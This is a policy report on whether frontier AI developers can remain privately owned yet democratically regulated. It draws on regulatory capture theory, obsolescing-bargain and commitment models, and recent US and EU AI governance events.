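# Whether frontier AI can stay privately owned and democratically regulated

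## What the arrangement is and how it could end

Private companies build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and democratic governments have begun to regulate them. Nobody knows whether that arrangement can last. The companies may become rich and indispensable enough to shape the rules that bind them. Or governments may decide that the technology is too important, especially for defence, to leave the main decisions about it to private owners.

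Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan a chemistry experiment, whereas older AI programs did a single job. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American ones. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers need a measurable stand-in for it. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The legislature expected those figures to become outdated, so it told a state department to review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.

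Frontier AI companies are turning to the stock market for money in late 2026. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June, and OpenAI has postponed its listing, probably until 2027. Several American states and the European Union have binding laws governing these companies, but the US federal government relies largely on promises. In September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary scheme that the president called "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

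In this report, regulated private ownership means that private owners decide what to build and keep the profits, within limits that elected lawmakers set and agencies and courts enforce. A publicly traded company still counts as private in this sense because its shareholders are not the state.

Ownership combines control rights, which let the holder decide how a company is run, with cash-flow rights, which entitle the holder to its profits. The two can be separated, and at Anthropic they largely are. Its seven founders together own about 10% of the company, Khaleej Times reported in *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), but they control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share that carries no claim on profits. A trust, whose own shares also carry no economic rights, elects a majority of the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust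 Fire The CEO?* explains. SpaceX concentrates power in one man, Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In practice, then, private ownership leaves decisions to a handful of people. Because the two kinds of rights can be separated, a government could also take a share of the profits without any say in how a company is run, or have a large say without owning any shares.

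### Three conditions

Regulated private ownership exists only while three conditions hold at once. The people with the control rights must actually run the company. Elected lawmakers must be able to bind the company, even against its wishes. The law must also restrain the government itself, so that officials act under statutes, courts can overrule them, and a company that quarrels with the president keeps its rights.

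In regulatory capture, an industry, through its own actions, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, which ends legislative authority. Under state control, government officials make a company's main decisions, whether or not the state owns shares, so its owners no longer direct it.

Legal restraint gets less attention than the other two conditions, but both depend on it. Owners will invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres only if they trust the government not to change the terms once the money is spent. They need a credible commitment, which is a promise they can believe because breaking it would harm the government or be blocked by law. Courts provide part of this commitment by ruling against the government when it acts unlawfully. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic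 a supply-chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

An executive branch that trades favours with companies weakens this restraint, and the chip trade shows what such dealing can look like. Nvidia designs many of the processors on which developers train their models. Phenomenal World (2025) credited personal lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, with persuading the president to drop a ban on chip sales to China. Fortune (2026) reported that in December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell China another chip, the H200, subject to a 25% fee on all sales. Huang argued publicly that America gains if China depends on American designs, and none of this proves a corrupt bargain. But when officials grant permissions one company at a time, for a fee, other companies learn that access to the president matters more than compliance with the rule.

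Regulatory capture and state control of AI companies can happen together. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes one way this could happen. A developer that gives the state a few percent of its shares may be doing so for political protection, because a government that profits from a company has less reason to investigate it or break it up. As a shareholder and large customer, the government also gains new ways to press the company to do what officials want, and voters lose from both effects.

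The arrangement requires democratic regulation as well as private ownership. China has privately owned AI developers, but no elected legislature oversees them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how Beijing steers these companies through procurement, registration rules and the allocation of computing power, and so has little need to seize them.

### What would count as drift

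The arrangement is stable if it keeps its main features after a shock, such as an accident, an election or a leap in capability, even if particular rules change. A tougher audit law passed after an accident is a sign that the arrangement is working. The same is usually true of a bill that fails in an open vote.

Drift is a change in who makes decisions that lasts longer than the shock that caused it. Legislative authority is drifting if agencies quietly stop enforcing statutes, or if the industry secures pre-emption (a national law that overrides state or provincial laws on the same matter) and nothing comparable replaces the state rules. Owner direction is drifting if officials keep a veto they took in an emergency, or move from setting limits to choosing products. Legal restraint is drifting if penalties track a company's standing with the president more closely than its conduct.

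A rule's survival shows little about whether industry has captured it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms, once they complied with American workplace limits on cotton dust, stopped pushing for changes. He inferred that they liked the limits because they made it harder for new competitors to enter. Carpenter and Moss reply in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or public support would explain the firms' behavior equally well. Similarly, an AI law that lasts ten years may be working well, or the industry may have made it ineffective.

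### Telling capture from lobbying

Companies are allowed to argue for their interests, and regulators often need their expertise. Formal political power, such as votes and offices, comes from law. Informal political power comes from money, organisation, expertise or force, and AI developers have a good deal of it. For instance, they can fund a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* points out that an industry has an advantage over citizens because it has far more at stake in a given rule than any one citizen does, and citizens mostly fail to organise in response.

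Lopsided influence is still not capture. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do the following:

1. Offer a measure of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to show it wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that measure and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted in order to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

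Suppose developers campaign against an outside audit requirement, and the legislature drops it. The campaign is evidence that the developers tried to influence the legislature. It is evidence of capture only if the audits would have served the public and the legislature would otherwise have kept the requirement. The developers' motive and their benefit from the outcome are not enough to establish capture.

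The public interest is hard to measure. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, so that capture means bending policy away from a statute's purpose. This test works well when an agency fails to enforce a law, but much less well when the dispute is over whether to have a law at all, as it is for frontier AI at the federal level. The remaining options are to use what majorities repeatedly vote for or an economist's estimate of costs and benefits, and Carpenter and Moss do not choose between them. Allegations of capture will therefore be easier to prove when they concern how AI laws are enforced than when they concern why no law exists.

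The White House Accord is a useful case for the test. Companies benefit from policing their own promises, but that alone doesn't settle whether the Accord meets the test. Crowell & Moring saw the Accord as a turn away from a June order under which the government would examine new models before release, though that scheme was also voluntary. That turn may be the policy shift the test requires, but someone would still have to show that closer scrutiny was the better policy and that the companies caused the change.

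Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or starting again. Older theorists worried about industries obtaining rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which companies get rules loosened or left unenforced. Both are possible in AI, since an established developer might welcome an expensive licence that keeps out competitors but still resent inspections. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard of proof may miss some real capture, but they accept this because they think false alarms are far more common.

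### The ladder of state involvement

Governments can control a company in many ways without seizing it. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, sorts these into thirteen sets of policy levers and predicts that Washington will use them one after another as its security worries grow. Soft nationalisation here means growing government control over private companies through contracts, reporting duties, release decisions and security rules, without formal seizure. Most of the options fall into six levels of control.

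1. Reporting duties. The developer keeps every decision but must tell the state what it is doing. California's law makes developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
2. Testing. Officials examine the models themselves. The June order in the United States set up a 30-day voluntary channel for access before release, according to The Cairo Review. In the European Union testing can be compulsory: since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European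 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.
3. Conditions on use. The state decides who may use a model and for what, for example by limiting a model with strong hacking skills to vetted customers. Governments can also push the other way, as the Pentagon did when it objected to Anthropic's own limits on military use.
4. A say over release. Officials can delay, restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can restrict access to the European market. In the United States the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its model Fable 5, after reports of a way round the safeguards. The Cairo Review found no settled answer to who had the authority to decide.
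5. Shareholding. The state holds part of the company, directly or through a public wealth fund, which holds company shares or other assets for the public and may pay dividends to citizens. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5%, Kalash notes.
6. Operation. Officials run the work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines the extreme case, a single national project under direct government control, and observes that the government could get there without literally nationalising anyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) thinks a partnership with willing companies likelier, because Washington has shown little interest in large state-run projects for decades.

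The rungs are ordered roughly from least to most government control, but shareholding is out of order because a passive 5% stake gives officials less control than a veto over releases, which requires no stake. In the discussion below the essay *Soft Nationalization*, a co-author also distinguished owning frontier AI from controlling it.

No single level of government control marks the end of regulated private ownership. Drug companies cannot sell a medicine until a regulator approves it, but they remain private companies whose owners choose what to develop. Whether government control over the release of AI models leaves owners in charge depends on where that control comes from. Owners still direct the company within known limits if a statute sets the criteria and the company can appeal to a court. But if officials improvise case by case, the company has to guess what they want, and eventually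 the officials are making its main decisions.

### Whose democracy

Most people who use American models live outside the United States and cannot vote there. American companies and officials want more such users, and Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes their recent moves as an attempt to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI. Yet decisions in Washington can affect these users' access, and their remedy is to switch to other models. According to the Cairo Review, unpredictable American intervention is likely to push foreign governments and firms towards Chinese models that anyone can download and run.

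Europeans are better placed because their own lawmakers can bind American companies that sell in the EU, though how firmly they can do so is unsettled. Meta has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine on Google under a different law, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

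"Democratically regulated" therefore has to be read narrowly, as regulated mainly by American federal and state lawmakers, who have legal authority over the companies and their owners, and secondarily by the EU. The arrangement could meet all three conditions even if most users cannot vote for any of these lawmakers.

### The evidence

Theory comes first because it explains why companies would want to control their regulators and why governments would want to control companies, though it doesn't show how often either happens. Formal models are then used to identify when a balance among companies, state and public could last. Histories of earlier regulated industries show how such arrangements fared over decades, though those industries only partly resemble AI, and statistical studies cover many more cases in much less detail. Interviews, documents and polls provide evidence about who shapes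 AI policy today. The next topics are election spending and lawmaking from 2024 to 2026, the US government's use of its power over AI companies, and its moves towards owning shares in them. The proposed safeguards come last, since there is little point in judging a remedy before knowing which of the three conditions is failing.

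## Theory of how regulated companies come to control their regulators

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists had long assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. Stigler treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply in return for votes and campaign resources. The state can tax, forbid and compel, which no company can do. An industry can use that power to seek a cash subsidy, a barrier against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products (butter makers would like the state to suppress margarine) or legally enforced prices.

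If an industry obtained cash from the government, new firms would enter to share it. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners had obtained import quotas rather than cash. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let in a single new trunk carrier since Congress created it in 1938.

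### Why the side with less at stake can win

A majority of voters could reject such favours. Stigler argues that they don't because elections are rare and bundle hundreds of issues together, so a voter seldom gains enough from learning about any one issue to justify the effort. A politician who turns down ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies, while most of the people spared the cost never notice.

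A hypothetical rule might cost five AI companies $200 million each per year and give 100 million people a benefit worth $15 each per year. The public would gain $1.5 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, for a net benefit of $500 million a year. But each company would have $200 million at stake, while each citizen would gain less than the value of an hour spent reading about the rule.

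Suppose also that $50 million of campaigning by either side shifts the chance of the rule passing by ten percentage points. Together, the companies would spend $50 million to save an expected $100 million a year. One company's $10 million share lowers the chance by two points, which is worth $4 million a year to that company, so it might prefer to let the other four pay. But it would recover its money within three years even if it acted alone, and five companies can easily see who hasn't contributed.

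To match the $50 million, each citizen would have to give 50 cents. If everyone gave, each person would get an expected $1.50 a year in return. But one person's 50 cents changes the odds by a billionth, which is worth about 1.5 millionths of a cent to the giver, so almost nobody gives. Stigler took this reasoning about group size from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021).

In 1980 the US Congress passed the Superfund act, which made polluters pay for cleaning up toxic waste. It did so over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after national coverage of the contaminated Love Canal neighbourhood. The arithmetic alone would imply that such laws could never pass. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite the case as evidence that the press can inform voters who would never have sought out the information themselves. They also cite the political scientist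 Gunnar Trumbull, whose case studies suggest that consumers and other scattered groups organise far more often than the theory predicts.

Stigler's statistical evidence was modest. He looked at the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to hold back a new competitor. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways specialised in long hauls on which trucks couldn't yet compete, and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of the variation for six-wheel trucks. The first two factors fit his theory, but any legislature that cared about its roads would have considered the third. His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker support. Over half of the estimated effects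 were statistically insignificant, and he said the results were not robust. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, still thought the economists' version of capture was the most promising theory available, but he found significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence.

### An official who needs both sides

In Stigler's account one group wins the contest. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the theory into mathematics and found that the winner should rarely get everything. His official maximises a political majority:

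M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number in the favoured group. The probability that a member of that group supports the official is f, which rises with the benefit per member after the group has paid for lobbying and organising. The probability that a voter outside the group opposes the official is h, which rises with the burden per person and falls with the money spent on winning those voters over.

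The official keeps shifting wealth to the favoured group until the votes gained from one more dollar equal the votes lost by taking it. This always happens before the burden on the losers is heavy enough to raise the most money. So even an industry that receives all the benefits of regulation gets less than it would as a well-run private cartel.

Peltzman then applied the idea to prices. Higher prices anger consumers but please producers by raising their profits, so the official sets a price between the competitive and monopoly levels. Near the competitive price, a small increase gains a good deal of producer support and loses few votes. Near the monopoly price, a further increase adds almost nothing to profit but still loses votes. The industry would get the monopoly price only if consumers did not react to price increases at all.

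This reasoning suggests that lawmakers would compromise on the illustrative AI rule. They might pass a version at 40% strength, which costs the companies $400 million and gives each citizen $6. After a frightening accident, more people would pay attention, opposition to weak rules would rise, and the same lawmakers might go to 80%, even though the companies had not captured them before the accident.

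Peltzman also predicted that growth in an industry makes it a more attractive target for regulation, because officials have more wealth to redistribute. He expected regulation to favor consumers relatively more in booms and producers relatively more in slumps. This conflicts with the common assumption that AI developers will control their regulators more firmly as they grow richer. But Peltzman assumed that the political process stays the same as the industry grows. If developers' new wealth also makes it easier for them to sway voters, regulation could shift in their favor. In his model, consumers and producers share the gains from growth, but he deliberately left open the size of each share.

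### What an agency can hide

Neither economist said much about the regulatory agency itself. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modeled the relationship between Congress, an agency and a regulated firm. The firm knows its own costs and Congress doesn't. The agency sometimes discovers them, and can then report them or pretend to have found nothing. An efficient firm profits when the agency hides what it found, so it has reason to reward the agency, perhaps by later hiring one of its officials.

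A hypothetical example shows what it costs to prevent this. Congress wants a service that costs an efficient firm $60 million and an inefficient firm $100 million, but it can't tell which kind of firm it is dealing with. If it pays a fixed $100 million, an efficient firm keeps $40 million as long as the agency doesn't reveal that the firm is efficient. Suppose officials get only half the value of what the firm spends on favours, because the firm has to disguise them. The firm can then offer officials favours worth up to $20 million, so Congress must pay them at least $20 million for an honest report.

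Congress could instead pay $50 million plus half of the firm's actual costs. An inefficient firm would still break even. An efficient one would gain only $20 million from silence, so the price of an honest report would fall to $10 million. But the firm would keep only half of every dollar it saves, so it would have less reason to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole find more generally that guarding against capture means lowering interest groups' stakes in regulation, which for firms means weaker incentives.

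The working-paper version, *The politics of government decision-making*, also rejects Stigler's idea that regulation goes to whichever group would pay most for it. A group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress ignorant, because the agency can help it simply by saying nothing.

AI developers are in a strong position on this account, since few industries know so much more than the legislators who oversee them. The model is about costs and prices and applies only loosely to safety, but the incentive is similar. If a government tester found a dangerous capability a week before a launch worth billions, and the finding would block the launch, the developer would have an enormous amount to gain from the tester's silence. A rule that instead required a narrower release and closer monitoring would reduce that gain, but it would also give the developer less reason to avoid building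 the dangerous capability in the first place.

### Capture without bribery

Officials can end up serving an industry without anyone paying them. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models in which companies influence regulators through information, job moves and pressure. In the pressure models, a company threatens officials instead of rewarding them. Even an official who wants to serve the public may back down if the company can tie the agency up in court or pay for a campaign against the agency's political allies.

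Information is probably the most important channel of regulatory capture in AI. Developers employ many of the people who know how to build and test frontier models, and they control the computing power that the largest tests need. An agency without its own computing power can read a developer's test results but can't repeat the tests at scale. Where access before release is voluntary, as in the United States, the developer also decides which version outsiders see and for how long.

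Even a body designed to be independent can have this dependence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body with independent experts on its board and the power to decide which models count as frontier models. The developers would fund it and help build its first tests. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* objects that a company which helps write the tests has shaped them before its own models take them, even if everyone acts in good faith.

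Dependence on industry information is not enough to show capture, however. Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which the regulator is entirely honest but must rely on companies' expertise because the field is so complex. Its decisions tend to favour the industry, but the public may still be better off than it would be with a ban or no regulation.

An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Moves from regulators to industry also affect officials who would never take such a job. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, reports that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. When so many people make this move, the lobbyist an official meets is often a former colleague. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, so an AI agency would have trouble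 avoiding the same situation.

Kwak's larger argument is about cultural capture, his term for regulators coming to see the world as the industry does. He says this happens because regulators trust people they regard as members of their own group, defer to people of high status, and avoid upsetting people they meet regularly. He tells of a bank executive who in 2010 introduced himself to someone he took for an official from the new consumer protection bureau. The person actually worked for the bank's regulator and replied, "No, I'm one of you."

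The evidence for these three causes comes mostly from experiments. People in laboratory games give more money to members of their own group, even when the researchers formed the groups at random. In another experiment, players offered more to people whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz. The effects and the sums were small, and they don't show that any regulator changed a decision. Bank regulators also had respectable economic arguments for loosening the rules before the 2008 crisis, so it is hard to tell persuasion from deference. Kwak fully conceded this problem two years later in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*.

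Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where the issues are complex and the agency has few resources, and AI regulation fits that description well. But he contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already want to protect the environment. An AI agency might similarly attract people who worry about AI. A shared outlook between officials and developers also wouldn't necessarily lead to lax rules, since some people in both groups might think the technology very dangerous.

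### Weak rules or high barriers

Capture theory makes two opposing predictions about AI. Developers might want weak rules for all of them, or the leading developers might want strict rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If any outcome counts as confirmation, the theory explains nothing, so it matters what evidence would distinguish the two predictions.

| Evidence | Industry obtains weak rules | Leading companies obtain barriers |
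|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Large and small developers oppose the rule together | Large developers support it and small ones oppose it |
| Compliance costs | Low for everyone | Much heavier, relative to revenue, for small or new developers |
| Enforcement | The agency rarely inspects or penalises anyone | The agency is strict with newcomers and lenient with established companies |
| Afterwards | New developers keep entering | Fewer enter, and the leaders' prices and profit margins rise |

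A rule that burdens small companies more than large ones doesn't by itself show capture. American law requires drug makers to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies bear that expense more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Either set of rules could be worth its cost, and neither counts as capture unless the large companies pushed for the provisions that hurt their rivals.

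Carpenter and Moss think regulated companies now seek weak rules more often than barriers to entry. Companies can easily unite behind deregulation because it saves all of them money, whereas a barrier helps some and hurts others. Carpenter and Moss cite the federal banking regulators who, in the 1990s and early 2000s, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and savings institutions they supervised.

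California's AI law also fits poorly with the prediction of high barriers, because its heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. Stigler found that oil import quotas similarly favored small firms. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. A revenue threshold can still hurt a fast-growing challenger that has just crossed it, so any barrier in California is most likely to affect mid-sized developers.

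### The case against a central AI regulator

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has used the political economy of regulation to argue against giving any regulator authority over AI models. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* sets out his objection to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have regulated models themselves rather than how people use them. Ball expected the political system to eventually abuse any such power, however carefully lawmakers wrote the statute. He thought such a regulator would almost certainly block or hinder many beneficial uses of AI in the long run.

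Stigler's work on substitutes suggests that an AI regulator might fall under the influence of industries that AI threatens, even if it resisted the AI developers. A general-purpose model competes with tutors, translators, lawyers and many others, and each group would have reason to lobby an agency that could restrict the model. Railways once lobbied for limits on trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

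Ball has supported a law aimed at developers. According to a September 2025 interview, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, new reasoning models impressed him, and he then backed SB 53, the successor to a bill he had fought. His position is therefore a judgement about how much regulatory power to create and when, which is easier to weigh than a blanket rule against regulation.

Carpenter and Moss give reasons to doubt that the danger of capture should decide whether to regulate. They expect most capture to be weak, meaning that the rule is still worth having. A rule with benefits B, costs K and damage from capture C is better than no rule as long as B − K − C is above zero. In the earlier example, B is $1.5 billion and K is $1 billion, so capture would have to destroy more than $500 million of value a year before abolishing the rule made sense.

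Moss and Carpenter argue that false alarms are common, citing cases that researchers have re-examined. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. The case of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill is less clear-cut. Industry did influence it, but Christopher Carrigan found that voters and elected legislators had also pushed it towards the industry and had given it aims that were hard to reconcile.

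Some agencies resist capture better than others, which suggests that an agency's design matters. Moss and Carpenter report that American public health agencies have kept more distance from the industries they regulate than the federal firearms bureau has from gun dealers, partly by building their own scientific expertise. For AI, that would mean an agency with its own testers and computing power. Dividing authority among several agencies is a less certain remedy. It makes secret deals harder, because a company would have to win over several regulators, but it spreads scarce experts more thinly.

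This evidence does not refute Ball's worry, because most of the agencies studied had decades to build expertise and a reputation. A new AI agency would start with little of either, in a field where companies know far more than officials do. The theories predict that industry influence will be strongest in these conditions. But even if the risk of capture is serious, Ball's argument holds only if a captured agency would do worse than the alternative, and legislatures and courts acting without a specialist agency would know even less about the models. The case for waiting is stronger if the regulator would have wide discretion to block models than if it would mainly collect and check information.

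Companies can also allege capture to defeat rules they dislike. Carpenter and Moss observe that people who allege capture often want to abolish a regulation that could be reformed, and they suspect that some of the fatalism about capture is strategic. A developer that opposes licensing may win little sympathy by complaining about its own costs, but it can warn that larger rivals will write the licensing rules to suit themselves. The warning may be correct, but a developer that makes it sincerely should be able to name the provision that would keep competitors out, show who asked for it, and propose a version without it.

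## Theory of why governments take control of private companies

Companies also have reason to fear the governments that regulate them. A company that hasn't built anything yet can go elsewhere if it dislikes the terms, but once it has spent its money it has little choice except to carry on. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and their host countries, the economist Raymond Vernon described how a government tends to offer generous terms to attract a mine or an oil field, then raise taxes, add conditions or take it over once it is working. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes it as the best-known model of relations between multinationals and host governments.

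### When investors can believe a promise

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, earns 130 and costs 20 to run. Before construction, the investor must expect to keep at least 120, so the government can ask for at most 10. After construction, the 100 is already spent and the owner will run the plant for anything above 20, so the government can take up to 110. An investor who foresees this won't build, and the surplus of 10 is lost.

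The government would like to promise to leave the owner alone. Suppose it promises to take nothing, and that breaking the promise would end private investment for good. Continued investment is worth 15 a year to the government, in jobs for example, starting next year. Let d be the discount factor, meaning the value the government puts today on one unit that it will receive next year. Keeping the promise pays if

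15 × d / (1 − d) ≥ 110

This requires d to be at least 110/125, or 0.88. Many governments would fall short. An administration might value next year's benefits at 95% of today's and see a 10% chance each year of losing office. If it doesn't care what its successors lose, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, so it takes the plant.

Assuming that investors never return makes the government's promise easier to believe. If they came back after five years, the government would lose at most 75 by breaking its word, less than the 110 it would gain from the seizure, so no amount of patience would make the promise believable. Courts can do more than patience because they can reduce the gain from seizure. If judges would make the government pay 60 in compensation, it would gain only 50, and a discount factor of 0.77 would be enough if investors never returned.

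### Evidence from telephone companies

Telephone networks are a good test case for this problem because their cables can't be moved and most voters would like cheaper calls. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compares privatised telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. It finds that a wide range of regulatory procedures could work satisfactorily, as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. *The Institutions of Regulation* draws the implication that rules on prices and market entry matter only once a country has ways to limit the regulator's discretion and settle disputes about those limits. Investors need limits on what officials may do, some difficulty in changing those limits, and a court or similar body to enforce them. Without any of these, private owners won't build,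 and the state may end up owning the network because nobody else will.

Investment in British telecommunications jumped even though Britain had little experience of regulating private utilities and no constitutional protection against government discretion. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, credit the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, along with several weaker supports that reinforced one another. They argue that the regulatory commitment could survive changes of regulators and ministers, provided that changes in government are not long-term.

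Evidence from five countries and one industry can show that legal restraint sometimes works, but statistical studies are needed to estimate how often governments break their word. The comparison suggests that a demanding statute with a right of appeal may protect AI investors better than a friendly executive order, because the next president can quickly withdraw the order.

Europe had only a few regulatory agencies independent of ministers in the early 1980s, but they were widespread by the end of the century. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, finds that governments set them up partly to make their commitments more credible as they privatised utilities. An independent AI agency might reassure the owners of AI companies in the same way. But it would be further from voters and would still depend on developers for much of its information, which could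 make regulatory capture more likely.

### Bargaining over favours

The government in Vernon's account wants revenue, whereas the politicians in *Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) want companies to do things that win votes. The standard example is hiring people the company doesn't need. The company's managers, who act for its shareholders in the model, would rather keep the money, so they and the politicians bargain over favours, subsidies and sometimes bribes.

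The outcome depends on who holds the control rights and who holds the cash-flow rights. Suppose first that politicians decide what the company does and that nobody pays bribes. Politicians can then push the company until its private owners are left with nothing, at which point

T = F − a × P

When a company does favours for politicians, the cost to the Treasury includes the state's share of the lost profit. Suppose a company would make $10 billion in profit without any favours. If the state owns nearly all of it, $10 billion of favours costs the Treasury about $10 billion. If private shareholders own all of it, the same favours cost the Treasury nothing, so politicians ask for more. A tightly regulated private company can therefore end up more politically directed than a state-owned one.

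If managers hold the control rights, politicians have to buy each favour with a subsidy, so the company does fewer favours but extracts more public money. All of these differences would disappear if bribery were unlimited. Suppose a favour is worth 3 to a politician and costs the company 5. A politician in control could order it, but the company would pay him between 3 and 5 not to. If managers were in control, he wouldn't offer enough to get it. The favour doesn't happen in either case, and the control rights affect only who pays whom.

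Shleifer and Vishny conclude that politicians always prefer to control firms themselves and, once they do, prefer to leave the profits in private hands, where they can extract more. Billon and Gillanders (2015), in *State Ownership and Corruption*, tested a simplified version of the model and found results consistent with it. A one percent increase in state ownership was associated with a $125 reduction in a firm's yearly informal payments. This is only a correlation, and firms with state owners may differ in other ways.

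Officials might want different favours from an AI developer, such as a data centre in a closely fought state or a military version of a model without the company's usual limits. These favours needn't be bad for the public. Shleifer and Vishny point out that politicians might want low pollution, and in the case of AI they might want more careful testing. Shleifer and Vishny's result concerns who makes the decisions, whether or not the decisions are good.

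Profits give owners some protection from political control. Shleifer and Vishny describe a "decency constraint", meaning that politicians can't openly subsidise a very profitable company without a scandal. Politicians therefore have little to offer the company's owners, who would rather keep their profits than make a deal. This may protect AI developers less than it would a profitable steelmaker, because much of the government help they need doesn't look like a subsidy. An official can speed up a grid connection, for example, without paying the developer anything. The Cairo Review lists chips, electricity, permits, government contracts and access to foreign markets among the things developers need from Washington.

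The model does not easily explain why politicians ever give up control, since the politicians in it always want control. To explain privatisation, Shleifer and Vishny had to go outside the model and add taxpayers, whose representatives resent paying for favours to other people's supporters. If this is right, regulated private ownership depends partly on a group inside government that bears the cost of political interference. That group may be weak in AI, because shareholders and customers would bear most of the cost.

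### What a contract can't specify

A government might also take over a service because private owners run it badly. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private supplier. If a contract could describe everything the government wanted, ownership wouldn't matter, since officials could write the same terms for a contractor or a public employee. Ownership matters because contracts are incomplete, and the facility's owner decides whatever they leave out. The argument also applies to regulation, since the paper notes that any regulatory policy is in effect an incomplete contract.

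The person running the service can look for ways to cut costs and ways to raise quality. The cost cuts also lower quality in ways the contract doesn't cover. A private owner can cut costs without permission and keep all of the savings, but must negotiate with the government to be paid for better quality, and so gets half its value. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, and gets less than a private owner would because the government can replace her and still use part of her idea.

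Suppose a shortcut saves $10 million and does $8 million of harm, while a separate improvement is worth $10 million. If the government could get half the value of a public manager's idea without her, the rewards in millions of dollars would be as follows.

| | Value to society | Private owner's reward | Public manager's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Improvement | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

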